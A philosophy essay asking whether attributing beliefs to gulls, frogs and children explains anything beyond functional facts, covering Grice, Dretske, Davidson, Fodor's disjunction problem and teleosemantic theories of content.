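# Do belief attributions explain anything beyond the functional facts?

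## The question and the redundancy argument

A belief attribution is a statement that a system (a person, an animal or a machine) believes something, made to explain or predict what the system does. People routinely explain one another's behavior this way, and biologists and engineers do the same for frogs, thermostats and language models. Philosophers disagree about whether such attributions explain anything or only redescribe what a full account of the system and its surroundings already covers.

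Herring gulls are a useful test case. On Jamestown Island in Virginia, they feed in winter on the wedge clam, whose shell they can open only by dropping it. *Suboptimal Foraging Behavior by Herring Gulls* (Gamble, 2000) describes how a gull pulls a clam from the mudflat, balances it in its bill, flies to hard ground, hovers, drops the clam, inspects the shell and starts again if it is still whole. Sometimes a gull drops an object and tries to catch it before it lands, up to twelve times in a row. Does the gull believe that unsupported objects fall, or does it merely behave in a way that suits a world where they do? Gamble does not credit the birds with any awareness that they are foraging well, and notes that evolution may select simple behavioural rules that produce complicated-looking foraging. To keep the case simple, suppose that a gull always treats dropped objects as falling, throughout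 its life.

### Beliefs, contents and functional facts

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than everyday speech does, for mundane matters as well as solemn convictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), to believe something is, more or less, to take it as true. Someone who reaches for the coffee mug on her desk believes that there is a mug there, whether or not she thinks about it. The content of a belief is what the believer takes to be the case, the "p" in "believes that p". If a man reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and accepts it, that claim is the content of his new belief. Other attitudes, such as doubt and hope, can have the same content.

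A state misrepresents when it has the content that p and p is false. The standard example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at passing flies. In *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, Roche and Sober suppose that a passing fly puts the frog into a neural state that triggers the tongue, and that a passing airgun pellet puts it into the same state. If the state has the content "that's a fly", the frog has misrepresented the pellet.

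Functional facts are facts about what causes a system's states, what those states cause, and what they were selected or designed to do, stated without the words "believes", "true" or "false". For example, certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes downward toward magnetic north, so bacteria that swim north along it reach deeper water, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. One can add, still without mentioning belief, that natural selection kept the magnets because they had this effect.

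The explanatory work of a belief attribution is what an explanation would lose without it: a prediction, a generalisation, or a counterfactual (a claim about what would have happened had things been different). Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, explain Sydney's walk to the fridge by saying that she wanted a beer and thought there was one in it. Suppose her flatmate had drunk the last bottle an hour before. If we leave out her belief, nothing about the fridge explains the walk, and we also lose the claim that she would have stayed on the sofa had she known the beer was gone.

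Psychologists can also make belief and fact vary independently on purpose. In the placebo studies that Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe, researchers give some smokers cigarettes with nicotine and others cigarettes without it, then tell half of each group that theirs contain nicotine and the other half that theirs do not. Believing that they were getting nicotine reduced smokers' cravings more than getting it did, so an account based only on the cigarettes' chemistry would be wrong.

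What kind of thing a belief is remains in dispute, and four positions recur.

- Representationalists hold that to believe that p is to have in one's head a representation with the content that p, which plays the right part in inference and action.
- Dispositionalists hold that it is to be disposed to act, and on recent versions also to think and feel, as though p were the case.
- Functionalists hold that a belief is whatever state has a certain causal role: evidence typically brings it about, it typically guides action, and it interacts with other mental states in characteristic ways.
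- Interpretationists hold that a creature believes that p if crediting it with that belief belongs to the best way of making sense of what it does.

The positions overlap, since many representationalists are functionalists about what makes a representation a belief, but they lead someone studying the gull to ask different questions. A representationalist asks what the bird's brain stores, while a dispositionalist asks what the bird would do in a wide range of situations, including whether it would show surprise if a clam stayed in the air. Fred Dretske, a representationalist, set a standard for belief that the bacteria don't meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a believer needs an integrated set of systems for tracking its surroundings, acquired partly through learning, but that exactly how rich the set must be is largely a question of terminology.

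### The redundancy argument

The argument against crediting the gull with a belief does not depend on choosing among these positions. The version below is a reconstruction, not any one author's text.

1. Attributing a belief adds something to an explanation only if the attribution could be correct while the belief's content is false.
2. Some states never occur while their supposed content is false.
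3. For those states, every prediction that one can draw from the belief also follows from the functional facts together with the facts about the world.
4. So, for those states, the attribution is redundant: it does no explanatory work.

Premise 1 has respectable support. Roche and Sober note that philosophers widely suppose that the possibility of error separates belief from the sense in which spots "mean" measles. According to *awareness of belief*, Donald Davidson thought that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it may be false.

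Whether premise 2 holds for a given animal depends on which content we attribute to its belief. In a task devised by the psychologist Bruce Hood, an experimenter drops a ball into an opaque tube that runs diagonally across a frame, and a child looks for the ball. Tecwyn and Buchsbaum (2018), in *Hood's Gravity Rules*, recount the results for ten two-year-olds. Nine searched directly beneath the opening on the first trial, eight on the second and nine on the third, although they saw each time where the ball had gone. Nine of the ten eventually learned the right place, but when Hood then moved the tube, five of those nine went back to searching straight below the opening. A child who believes that dropped things fall straight down therefore believes something false about that ball, whereas "dropped things fall" is true of it, because the ball does go down, though not straight.

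The gull's supposed belief can be free of error only if it is of this weaker kind. A belief can also avoid error because someone has defined its content very broadly. For example, a frog that believes only "that's a fly or a pellet" is right about the pellet too. But the content of the gull's supposed belief is ordinary, and it stays true because gravity is constant.

There is a gap between the first two premises. Premise 1 concerns what *could* happen, whereas the evidence for premise 2 is usually that something never *has* happened. The evidence is that an inner state has matched a condition in the world without exception over some range of circumstances. For the gull, that range is the surface of the Earth. In an orbiting cabin, a clam would hang beside the bird's bill after release. If the gull still looked for the clam below, its belief (supposing it has one) would be false. A defender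 of the argument can reply by narrowing the conclusion, so that the attribution explains nothing further within the range where the regularity holds. That conclusion is weaker than the one the argument seems meant to establish, and whether it is true depends largely on whether an explanation of behaviour inside the range can depend on what would happen outside it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If a gull believes that released clams fall and wants clam meat, we can predict that it will drop a clam over hard ground and then fly down to look. The same prediction follows from a behavioural rule (with a clam in the bill and hard ground below, let go, then descend) plus the fact that clams fall. Gamble concluded that vehicles on the road cause some gulls to drop clams on the grass instead. To account for this, the rule needs a clause about cars, and so does the explanation by belief,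 since the belief that released clams fall contains nothing about cars.

The substitution is possible because the gull's supposed belief always matches the world. We can replace "the gull believes that the clam will fall" with "the gull is in such-and-such a state, and the clam will fall" wherever it appears in the explanation. In Sydney's case, the same replacement would introduce a false statement, because there is no beer.

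### Two rivals to the belief

The phrase "functional facts together with the facts about the world" combines two different rivals to a belief attribution. One is the fact that clams fall. The other is whatever mechanism inside the gull connects seeing hard ground with opening its bill. A belief attribution might be a better explanation than one of them but not the other, so it should be compared with each separately.

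To compare it with the outside fact, we can look for a case where the behaviour occurs without that fact. In the tube case, the child searches beneath the opening although no ball is there, so the ball's being there cannot be the reason for the search. The imagined gull provides no such case as long as it stays on Earth.

Comparing the belief with the inner mechanism is harder, because a mechanism operates whether or not p is the case and can account for a mistaken search as easily as for a correct one. The belief therefore has to be tested against a particular mechanism. Children might, for example, search the place nearest to where the ball disappeared, or expect every moving thing to keep to a straight line. Either habit should cause the same trouble when the ball travels upward or sideways, but children did better with film of a ball sucked up a tube, and two-year-olds did better with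 a tube laid horizontally. Tecwyn and Buchsbaum conclude that the error is specific to falling. A narrower rule, "when something drops, look under the opening", would still fit those results. However, telling children how the tube guides the ball also improves their searching, and a fixed rule gives no reason to expect that.

With animals, a mechanism often explains the behavior better than a belief does. Seven of nine cotton-top tamarins searched beneath the opening on their first trial, but only two of nine did on their second, whereas Hood's two-year-olds kept searching there. Dogs searched there on eight of sixteen first trials in one study and five of sixteen in another, and the second figure is about chance for three places. Macaques prefer to look for food beneath a solid shelf, as if they thought it had fallen through. In *Searching Beneath the Shelf in Macaque Monkeys*, Southgate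 and Gomez found that this preference does not come from expecting the food to be there, and their title gives a foraging bias as the alternative. Yet *Evidence of object permanence, short-term spatial memory, causality, understanding of object properties*, a later study of hoofed animals, lists the same two macaque species among those with a gravity bias. Searching below is evidently not enough to determine what, if anything, a monkey believes.

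The vocabulary can mislead in a similar way when the tendency is inborn. In *A spontaneous gravity prior*, Bliss, Vasas and colleagues (2023) hatched chicks in darkness and gave them a choice between a red circle moving up one screen and a red circle moving down another. The chicks spent a median of 60.5% of the measured time on the side of the rising circle, where 50% would mean no preference. The researchers call this a "gravity prior", meaning an assumption held before any evidence, and suggest that upward movement is a sign of life because lifeless things do not keep rising on their own. The preference suits a world with gravity, but a chick could have it without assuming anything about lifeless things.

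Distinguishing the two rival explanations, the outside fact and the mechanism, also reveals a difficulty for premise 1. The possibility of error helps show that a belief attribution adds something to the outside fact, but not that it adds anything to the mechanism, which explains both Sydney's fruitless walk to the fridge and a successful one. If a description of the mechanism is enough to make a belief redundant, then it threatens fallible beliefs too, and the argument's emphasis on error is misplaced. If it is not enough, something other than fallibility must make the difference. Perhaps the difference is that a single inner state has many causes and affects many kinds of behaviour, which could also be true of a state that was never false.

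### Redundant does not mean false

Belief attributions can be redundant and still true, just as a timetable that lists a train at both 15:00 and 3 p.m. is redundant but contains no error. The argument's conclusion is thus compatible with the gull really believing that clams fall. Roche and Sober separate whether an organism has beliefs from whether an organism with beliefs has false ones, and an animal could in principle have beliefs without having any false ones. The argument is therefore much more modest than eliminativism, the view that nothing is a belief and that the word will be discarded as "witch" and "phlogiston" were.

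How much this helps someone who thinks the gull has the belief depends on what beliefs are. For a dispositionalist, a gull that is disposed in all kinds of situations to act as though clams fall does believe that they fall, and the attribution is a true, compact report of those dispositions. For a representationalist, the attribution is true if and only if the right representation is in the bird's head, and being able to predict the gull's behaviour without the attribution doesn't settle whether it is. Interpretationists have the hardest time defending the belief. If the gull believes only what the best interpretation attributes to it, and that interpretation doesn't need the belief, it is hard to see what would make the attribution true.

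## Whether a belief must be able to be false

The redundancy argument starts from the premise that a belief attribution adds something to an explanation only if the belief could be false. Several philosophers have defended requirements that sound like this one, but most of them were asking what it takes to have a belief, or any state with content, rather than what makes it useful to mention the belief. If a state must be able to be false to be a belief, and the gull's state can't be false, then the gull has no such belief, and attributing one to it is incorrect rather than redundant.

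### Natural meaning and misrepresentation

The modern discussion goes back to Grice's *Meaning* (1957), which distinguishes two uses of the verb "to mean". Spots that mean measles have what Grice called natural meaning, which is factive: if something naturally means that p, then p. It is therefore inconsistent to say that the spots meant measles but the patient didn't have measles. Three rings on a bus's bell have nonnatural meaning. They can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has made a mistake and the bus isn't full.

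Grice was writing about signs and speech. He explained nonnatural meaning partly through a speaker's intention to produce a belief in an audience, so he took belief for granted and did not explain how it can be false. But his contrast yields a short argument about belief:

1. Whatever a state naturally means is so.
2. A person can believe that p when p is false.
3. So believing that p cannot consist merely in being in a state that naturally means that p.

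The premises are hard to dispute. The conclusion means that anyone who hopes to explain belief in terms of causes has to explain what lets a state have the content that p when p is false.

Fred Dretske called the natural relation indication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), he held that a state indicates a condition when the condition obtains and has a probability of one, given the state and certain background circumstances. A state therefore cannot indicate a condition that does not obtain. Feser (2010) recounts Dretske's example of a faulty doorbell. When a fault sets the bell off, the ringing does not naturally mean that someone is at the button, because a natural sign stands for whatever actually caused it.

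Indication doesn't need an observer either. Gökel (2018) explains in *The Trouble of Misrepresantation in Dretske's Information-Theoretic Account* that Dretske thought it confused to suppose that a world without intelligent life to interpret information would contain none. What a state indicates is thus already part of the functional facts and the facts about the world, so an attribution that reported only what the gull's state indicates would add nothing to them.

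One simple causal theory makes false belief impossible. On this theory, a state represents cats if and only if the presence of a cat always causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a small fox causes Joan to have the belief that cats usually cause in her. Cats are then no longer the only cause, so on this theory the content of her belief is "a cat or a small fox", and the belief is true. The same would happen with any other mistake she could make.

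In his 1986 paper *Misrepresentation*, Dretske proposed instead that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. For example, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can no longer secrete any. Similarly, a state with the function of indicating cats may occur when the animal is a fox, and it then misrepresents the fox as a cat. Other theorists also require that a representation be capable of error. Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, holds every account of representation to this criterion and doubts that the standard accounts can meet it.

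Dretske's requirement is easier to satisfy than it may seem. A pineal gland that has never failed still has a function it could fail to perform, and likewise a state that has never occurred in the wrong circumstances can still be a representation. If the gull has a state whose function is to indicate that released objects fall, that state can represent this even though its record on Earth is perfect.

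The encyclopedia also argues more directly that a state can be the belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on others, so it must be capable of misrepresenting the weather. But this condition implies only that the state would be false if it occurred on a dull day, not that it can occur on one. And a state whose content is true on every possible day could never be false. The encyclopedia extends the requirement only to "most kinds" of representational state.

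### Davidson's stronger requirement

Donald Davidson required much more of a believer than the capacity to be wrong. His *Rational Animals* discusses an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak, the cat swerves at the last moment and runs up a maple, and the dog stands barking up at the oak. Malcolm said that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. If Malcolm is right, the dog has a false belief and so meets the requirement that believers be capable of error, but Davidson still denied that the dog has beliefs.

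His first doubt was about which belief the dog is supposed to have. The oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog also think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? And can it have a belief about a tree at all without many general beliefs about trees, for instance that they grow, need water and burn? Davidson saw no way of telling whether a dog has beliefs like these. He thought that such doubts pointed towards language without proving that thought requires it, and he added an argument in three steps:

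1. A creature that has any thoughts has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of a belief, that is, of a state that may be true or false.
3. A creature that has the concept of a belief has language.

Davidson uses surprise to support the step from having beliefs to having the concept of a belief. In his example, he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised, he has to notice the contrast between what he believed and what he believes now, and so come to believe that his earlier belief was false. Merely losing the belief would not be enough. Davidson holds that having any belief requires having many, and that no creature could have that many without being open to such surprises.

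Davidson's step from the concept to language is weaker. Two people who talk to each other have to take themselves to be talking about one world, about which either may be mistaken, so language is enough to supply the idea of objective truth. Davidson admitted that he did not know how to show that nothing else could supply it. He offered an analogy instead of an argument: someone bolted to the ground could tell in which direction an object lay but not how far away it was, because fixing the distance takes a second position.

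Roskies argues in *Davidson's Master Argument* that the argument fails however we understand "the concept of a belief". Suppose it means the ability to recognise that someone else believes something false. On the standard tests, children acquire this ability at around four. But two- and three-year-olds already tell people what they think and want, so a creature can have beliefs without the concept. Some psychologists use less demanding tests and credit infants with the ability before they can talk. If they are right, the concept does not require language.

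Davidson's coin example suggests a more modest reading, on which a creature has the concept if it grasps that the world may differ from how it takes the world to be. For this reading, Roskies cites an experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn. Wynn showed infants as young as five months a toy, hid it behind a screen, put a second toy behind the screen, and then lowered the screen. The infants looked longer if only one toy was there than if there were two. Non-human primates also look longer when something violates their expectations. Roskies concludes that surprise comes more than a year before speech in infants and occurs in animals that never speak. She grants that there is no compelling evidence yet that animals attribute beliefs to one another.

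Davidson distinguished being surprised from being startled, and he held that a creature may discriminate, learn and generalise without grasping any contrast between what it believes and what is the case. He could therefore reply that the infants' longer looking might show only that their visual systems have registered a mismatch. Looking times alone can't rule this out. But if behaviour like the infants' does not count as surprise, we can no longer use surprise to identify believers who cannot speak, and the case for denying that there are any depends on the link with language that Davidson could not prove. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) also finds his defence of both the concept and language requirements too compressed to be convincing.

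Davidson explicitly answered another objection, that we explain and predict what dogs do by attributing beliefs to them and have no practical alternative. He agreed that we do this, but compared us with someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and explains a missile's path by its desire to destroy an aeroplane. This observer may have no better explanation and may be justified in giving it, but is still wrong. Davidson allowed that animals resemble us far more than missiles do. Even so, he thought we could go on explaining their behaviour by beliefs while recognising that they have none. He also thought their behaviour was too simple to need so rich a pattern of explanation. On his view, calling the dog a believer is useful but false, whereas the redundancy argument allows that the gull may have its belief but denies that mentioning it is useful.

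Davidson's argument from surprise also differs in scope from the first premise of the redundancy argument. It concerns a creature's beliefs taken together, and it is meant to show that a believer must be open to surprise about some things. In a later essay, *The Emergence of Thought*, he made the stronger claim that nobody can believe something without knowing that they may be wrong. Yet in the same passage he allowed "rare exceptions" to the rule that the truth of a thought is independent of the thinker. A creature capable of error in general might still have particular beliefs that could not be false. The first premise implies that no such belief can explain anything, and neither Grice's contrast nor Dretske's theory nor the argument from surprise supports that premise.

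### Five senses of "cannot be false"

A belief may be unable to be false for quite different reasons:

- **The content is a necessary truth.** It would have been true however the world had turned out, as with the belief that 17 is prime.
- **Thinking it makes it true.** Anyone who thinks "I am now thinking" is right.
- **The state is factive.** Nobody can know that there is beer in the fridge unless there is.
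- **The content is a safe one.** An interpreter has chosen it so broadly that whatever triggers the state makes it true, as with "a cat or a small fox".
- **The world has never varied.** The gull's belief that released clams fall has been true every time because gravity has never failed.

### Necessary truths

Suppose a teacher asks a class to write down whether 17 is prime. Ruth writes that it is. Owen writes that it isn't, because he thinks 3 divides it. Dinah has never understood what a prime number is and leaves the line blank. Ruth's belief cannot be false. But 17 is prime for all three children, so this fact can't explain why they respond differently. They respond differently because Ruth believes 17 is prime, Owen believes it isn't, and Dinah has no belief either way.

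The attribution to Ruth also supports an ordinary counterfactual. If she had been ill on the day of the lesson, she might have left the line blank, as Dinah did. To make sense of this, we only have to imagine Ruth without her belief, not a world in which 17 is divisible by 3.

Her case distinguishes false belief from failure to believe, which the redundancy argument conflates. Someone has a false belief if she believes that p when p is false, and she fails to believe a truth if she has no view on it or believes the opposite. Owen's false belief is that 17 is *not* prime. That belief has a different content from Ruth's, so his mistake does not make it possible for hers to be false.

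Either contrast can show that a belief explains something that the fact does not. Sydney walks to the fridge although there is no beer in it, so the behaviour occurs without the fact, while in Dinah's case the fact holds without the behaviour. The first premise of the redundancy argument mentions only false belief, so it is correct only if false belief is the sole contrast that can make an attribution explain more than the fact does. Ruth's class shows that there are others. Butterfill similarly argues in *awareness of belief* that, because people act on their own beliefs, we need to know how those beliefs differ in order to coordinate with them, regardless of whose are false.

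A defender of the premise might deny that Ruth's belief is about a necessary truth. Robert Stalnaker, who thinks of contents as sets of possible situations, has suggested that mathematical ignorance is often ignorance about what a sentence means. On this approach, Ruth believes that the sentence "17 is prime" expresses a truth, and Dinah lacks that belief. The belief could have been false, since the words could have meant something else. But suppose the children have to set out 17 chairs in equal rows. Ruth says at once that it can't be done except in a single line, while Owen starts making three rows. They seem to differ about the number, not the sentence. The defender can reply that each child also has a belief about these chairs, which could be false. That is true, but the belief that 17 is prime explains why Ruth gives the right answer about chairs, sweets and long division alike.

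Grice's test is informative only if we apply it to a verb in general, because every statement entails a necessary truth. On the usual definition, one statement entails another if the first cannot be true while the second is false. Since 17 cannot fail to be prime, "Ruth believes that 17 is prime" entails that 17 is prime, just as "those spots mean measles" entails that there is measles. But "Ruth dislikes Tuesdays" also entails that 17 is prime. The verb "believes" passes the test because people believe many false things. Dretske's definition of indication has the same limitation. The probability that 17 is prime is one whatever state Ruth is in, so her hunger indicates that 17 is prime just as much as her belief does.

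The redundancy argument can be repaired if its first premise says that an attribution adds something to the facts about the world only if the belief could occur without the fact *or the fact without the belief*. The second premise must then be stronger too, so the argument covers only states that occur when, and only when, their content is true. Ruth's belief is not such a state. Whether a description of her brain activity could replace the belief is a separate question, which arises equally for Owen, whose belief is false.

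### Self-verifying thoughts and knowledge

The thought "I am now thinking" can't be false when someone thinks it, because thinking it is a case of thinking. It still isn't a necessary truth, since the thinker might have been in a dreamless sleep. In 1988, the philosopher Tyler Burge described such thoughts as self-verifying. One of his more specific examples is the judgment "I am thinking that writing requires concentration". A person who makes this judgment thereby thinks that writing requires concentration. Self-verifying thoughts look like good candidates for Davidson's rare exceptions.

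People often lack such beliefs when they would be true. Someone absorbed in a crossword is thinking, but probably not about the fact that she is thinking. Suppose a psychologist asks a volunteer to press a button whenever she notices that she is thinking. The volunteer plans her dinner for three minutes and then presses the button. She was thinking the whole time, so the fact that she was thinking does not explain why she pressed it when she did. Her belief that she was thinking does explain this, because she formed it only after three minutes. The repaired argument therefore fails to show that her belief is redundant. It also treats the fact as something outside the believer that could replace the belief, but the volunteer's judgement is part of what makes it true, at that moment, that she is thinking.

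Knowledge can't be mistaken because of how we use the word "know". If Sydney knows that there is beer in the fridge, there is beer in the fridge. If her flatmate has finished the last bottle, Sydney still walks to the fridge, and we only have to stop describing her as knowing. The belief that sent her there could have been false all along. Grice's example of spots that mean measles is similar. A rash that looks just like measles may have another cause, and then it does not mean measles, but it can still appear.

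Some philosophers hold that knowing is a mental state in its own right rather than a belief that meets further conditions. On their view, Sydney is in a different mental state once the beer is gone, so a state that could not have been false may explain her earlier trips. Even then, the beer alone would not explain them, because a visitor who doesn't know the beer is there stays on the sofa. Whether we should explain actions by knowledge instead of belief is a further question.

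### Safe contents and unvarying surroundings

The repaired argument does apply where a belief is held exactly when it is true. Roche and Sober describe an imaginary frog with only two possible beliefs: that a fly or an airgun pellet is present, and that neither is. Whenever a fly or a pellet is present, the frog forms the first belief with probability one, and whenever neither is present, it forms the second with probability one, so it is never wrong and never misses a fly. Its beliefs change from moment to moment, but unlike the beliefs in Ruth's classroom, they never differ between two occasions on which the surroundings are alike.

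A real frog would miss a fly behind its back and so fail to form the belief. A safe content explains little about this failure, because the interpreter obtained the content by listing what triggers the frog's state, and that list already explains why the frog does not respond to a fly it cannot see. By contrast, nobody works out the content of Ruth's belief by listing the teachers' remarks, printed tables and attempts at division that have led pupils to that belief.

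A belief explains less when its content is safe. We can explain why Joan puts out cat food for a fox if she believes that there is a cat outside, but not if she believes only that there is a cat or a small fox outside. And if a large rabbit sets off the same state next week, the interpreter will add rabbits to the content, again after the event and without having predicted it. The redundancy argument therefore holds for safe contents, provided that they are the right ones to attribute. An interpreter who prefers the content "a cat" will reject the argument's second premise.

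The gull's case is different because its surroundings, not an interpreter, keep its belief true. The gull also never lacks the belief, since we are supposing it treats dropped objects as falling all its life. The repaired argument therefore holds here too but, like the original, it holds only for a gull that stays on Earth.

An unbroken regularity doesn't guarantee that a belief is true. In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, Mendelovici (2016) uses "reliable misrepresentation" to mean getting things wrong in the same way all the time. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high every morning is consistent but always wrong. Similarly, a gull that expected every clam to fall twice as fast as clams do could drop them successfully all its life and never have a true belief about their speed. We therefore can't call the gull's belief error-free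 until we have settled its content, and the regularity alone can't settle it. By Dretske's definition, every state of the gull, including its hunger, indicates that released clams fall, because on Earth the probability that they fall is one whatever state the gull is in.

A constant world does not by itself make a belief attribution redundant. Suppose one hand-reared gull let go of clams but never looked down for them. Clams fall for this gull as they do for the others, so their falling could not explain the difference. We might explain it by saying that the other gulls believe that clams fall and this one does not. Similarly, 17 is always prime, but it is still informative to say which pupils believe it, because pupils differ. Attributing the belief to gulls is redundant only if neither gravity nor the gulls vary.

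## Choosing between contents that can be false and contents that cannot

The redundancy argument works for a safe content only if the state has that content. The frog snaps at both flies and pellets, which is compatible with both the safe content "that's a fly or a pellet" and the riskier content "that's a fly". Anyone who applies the argument to the frog, or resists it, needs a reason to prefer one content to the other.

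### The disjunction problem

Suppose that a pellet flies past, the frog goes into the neural state that flies usually cause, and someone calls this a mistake. There is an easy way to deny it:

1. The state represents whatever causes it.
2. Flies and pellets both cause it.
3. So it represents that a fly or a pellet is present.
4. A pellet is present, so the state is true.

The same reasoning made Joan's belief about the fox true. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the wider content joins two conditions with "or". He raised it in *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (Fodor 1984) against the causal theories of Dennis Stampe and Fred Dretske. However, Roche and Sober think both men had anticipated the problem and that their theories escape it.

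According to the chapter *Covariance II*, it doesn't help to reply that pellets don't cause the state reliably. Whenever a pellet does cause the state, we can describe the circumstances in enough detail that pellets reliably cause it in those circumstances. Besides, some mistakes are systematic. If a person takes shrews for mice every time, shrews reliably cause her "mouse" thoughts.

The problem also arises without the word "or". Roche and Sober admit that it sounds odd to credit a frog that can't tell flies from pellets with the thought "fly or pellet". They suggest "that's a small dark object" instead, which is just as safe from error if flies and pellets are the only small dark objects around. The problem can also arise without a false belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the question "What kind of animal is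 named 'Fido'?" makes someone think of dogs. She has not mistaken the question for a dog, but a causal theory still has to explain why her "dog" thought is not partly about questions.

Fodor called the theory behind step 1 the crude causal theory. In his 1987 formulation, a symbol expresses a property if the laws of nature ensure that all and only instances of the property cause the symbol to occur. The theory rules out error, as in Joan's case, because only cats can cause a state that means "cat". It also rules out ignorance, because every cat must cause such a state, including cats that nobody has seen. Fodor admitted that this second consequence is preposterous.

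A state that met both conditions would occur exactly when its content was true, and the repaired redundancy argument applies to just such states. So if the crude causal theory were correct, every belief would be redundant, including Sydney's belief that there is beer in the fridge. But Sydney can still have that belief when the beer is gone, so the theory is wrong about her. That makes it a poor reason for giving the frog a content that cannot be false.

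Fodor's remedy was to compare the two causal connections. Shrews cause "mouse" thoughts only because they look like mice. If mice didn't cause these thoughts, shrews wouldn't either. But someone who learned to tell the animals apart would stop having "mouse" thoughts about shrews and still have them about mice. The shrew connection depends on the mouse connection, but not the other way round, so the thought means "mouse".

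*Covariance II* objects that Fodor gets his asymmetry only by breaking the mouse and shrew connections at different points. We can break a connection before the mousy look, so that the animal stops looking like a mouse, or after it, so that the look stops causing the thought. If a disease disfigured all the mice, shrews would still cause the thought. If the look stopped causing the thought, neither animal would cause it. Fodor breaks the mouse connection after the look and the shrew connection before it. The remedy is even harder to apply to a frog that could never learn to tell flies from pellets.

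Another approach is to replace "always causes" with a weaker relation, such as positive correlation. Sober, Shapiro and Roche note in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that if a belief's content is whatever is positively correlated with it, misrepresentation is obviously possible. A fly can make the frog's state more likely without being there every time the state occurs. But we still need a way to pick out one content, because the state is also correlated with the images of flies on the frog's retina. Explaining why the state is about the fly and not the retinal image is known as the distality problem.

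Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, examined eight theories that determine content from causes and probabilities alone, together with 240 combinations of them. On one theory, a state means X if the probability of X, given the state, is one. This theory can't favour "fly" over "fly or pellet", because if the first has probability one, so does the second. Another theory requires only that the state make X more probable, and it can't favour the fly over the retinal image. Some theories handle the disjunction problem and others the distality problem, but none handles both. Roche and Sober accept that some beliefs may have contents that are never false, but they object to theories on which no belief could be false.

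### How function allows for error

Teleosemantic theories hold that content depends on biological function, usually understood as what natural selection preserved a trait for doing. One is Dretske's proposal that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan's version gives more weight to how an animal uses the state. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's explanation of it, a frog's visual system produces a signal, and its prey-catching system responds by shooting out the tongue. The signal's content is whatever had to be present for this response to help the frog's ancestors survive in the usual way, which is food. Pellets may also trigger the signal, but they are not food, so a signal triggered by a pellet is false.

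On a theory of this kind, a state could even be false most of the time. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, imagines that vervet monkeys, which have an alarm call for eagles, usually give it because of clouds and aeroplanes. A monkey that responds to a false alarm only looks up needlessly, but one that ignores a real eagle could die. The call still means "eagle", because looking up is useful only when there is an eagle. On this view, step 1 of the widening argument is wrong, because a state need not represent everything that causes it.

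Defenders of teleosemantics nevertheless disagree about what the frog's signal means. Fodor asked them to suppose that, where the frog lives, all flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so natural selection does not seem to settle which the signal represents. Papineau replies that a frog gains nothing by catching a speck of dirt. But it also gains nothing by catching an insect it fails to swallow, or by swallowing one it fails to digest. By the same reasoning, the signal might mean "stomach filler" or "source of nutrients".

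Papineau stops this sequence by appealing to a part's specific function, the most immediate effect it is supposed to have within the larger system. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. If the blood carries no oxygen, the lungs may be at fault. Similarly, if a frog catches an insect but can't swallow it, its prey-catching system has still performed its specific function. Papineau concludes that the signal means there is a flying insect in a certain direction, although in 2003 he had argued that its content was indeterminate.

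Karen Neander reached a different conclusion by asking what the frog's visual system was selected to respond to. It can't detect nutritional value, so natural selection can't have favoured it for doing so. It does respond to things that are small, dark and moving, and on her theory that is what the signal represents. A healthy frog therefore makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet, although a frog with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, is mistaken when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand.

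The table compares these proposals with two others that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes.

| Proposed content | Proponent | If a pellet triggers the signal | If a small, dark, edible moth triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, dark, moving thing | Neander | True | True |
| Frog food | Millikan | False | True |
| Small, dark, moving frog food | Nicholas Agar | False | True |
| Flying insect | Papineau | False | True |
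| Fly | Manolo Martínez | False | False |

These philosophers largely agree about what triggers the signal, what the signal makes the frog do, and how snapping helped earlier frogs. They disagree about which of these facts determines the content. This helps defenders of redundancy, who can say that the functional facts are already known and the rest is a choice of label. Some philosophers accept that there may be no single right answer for a frog. Bergman, for instance, compares the indeterminacy to vagueness and argues that it probably doesn't extend to human beliefs.

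Others reply that the choice depends on what we want to explain. Neander defends the content she proposes as the one scientists need to explain how frogs see. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's approach, arguing that it makes better sense of behaviour. Their disagreement is partly about the kimu, imaginary creatures that Paul Pietroski invented. A mutation makes some kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things cause in a kimu means that there are no snorf about. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, these kimu would eagerly go to it.

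We can predict this disaster if we attribute the content "that's red" to the kimu, but not if we attribute "no snorf here". Papineau thinks "no snorf here" is still acceptable if the state does nothing except keep kimu away from snorf, and that "red" becomes the better choice if their vision also guides them towards apples or away from blood. In the simple version of the story, though, we can predict the disaster without either content, just by knowing that kimu approach red things.

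Constant background conditions raise another difficulty for Millikan. A frog's snap also needs gravity and oxygen to succeed, so her theory seems to imply that the signal means, in part, that gravity has its usual strength. One reply restricts a state's content to conditions that do not normally hold when the state is absent. This restriction would also prevent any state of the gull from meaning that released clams fall, since they fall whether or not an animal has that state.

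### A frog that is never wrong and a frog that takes risks

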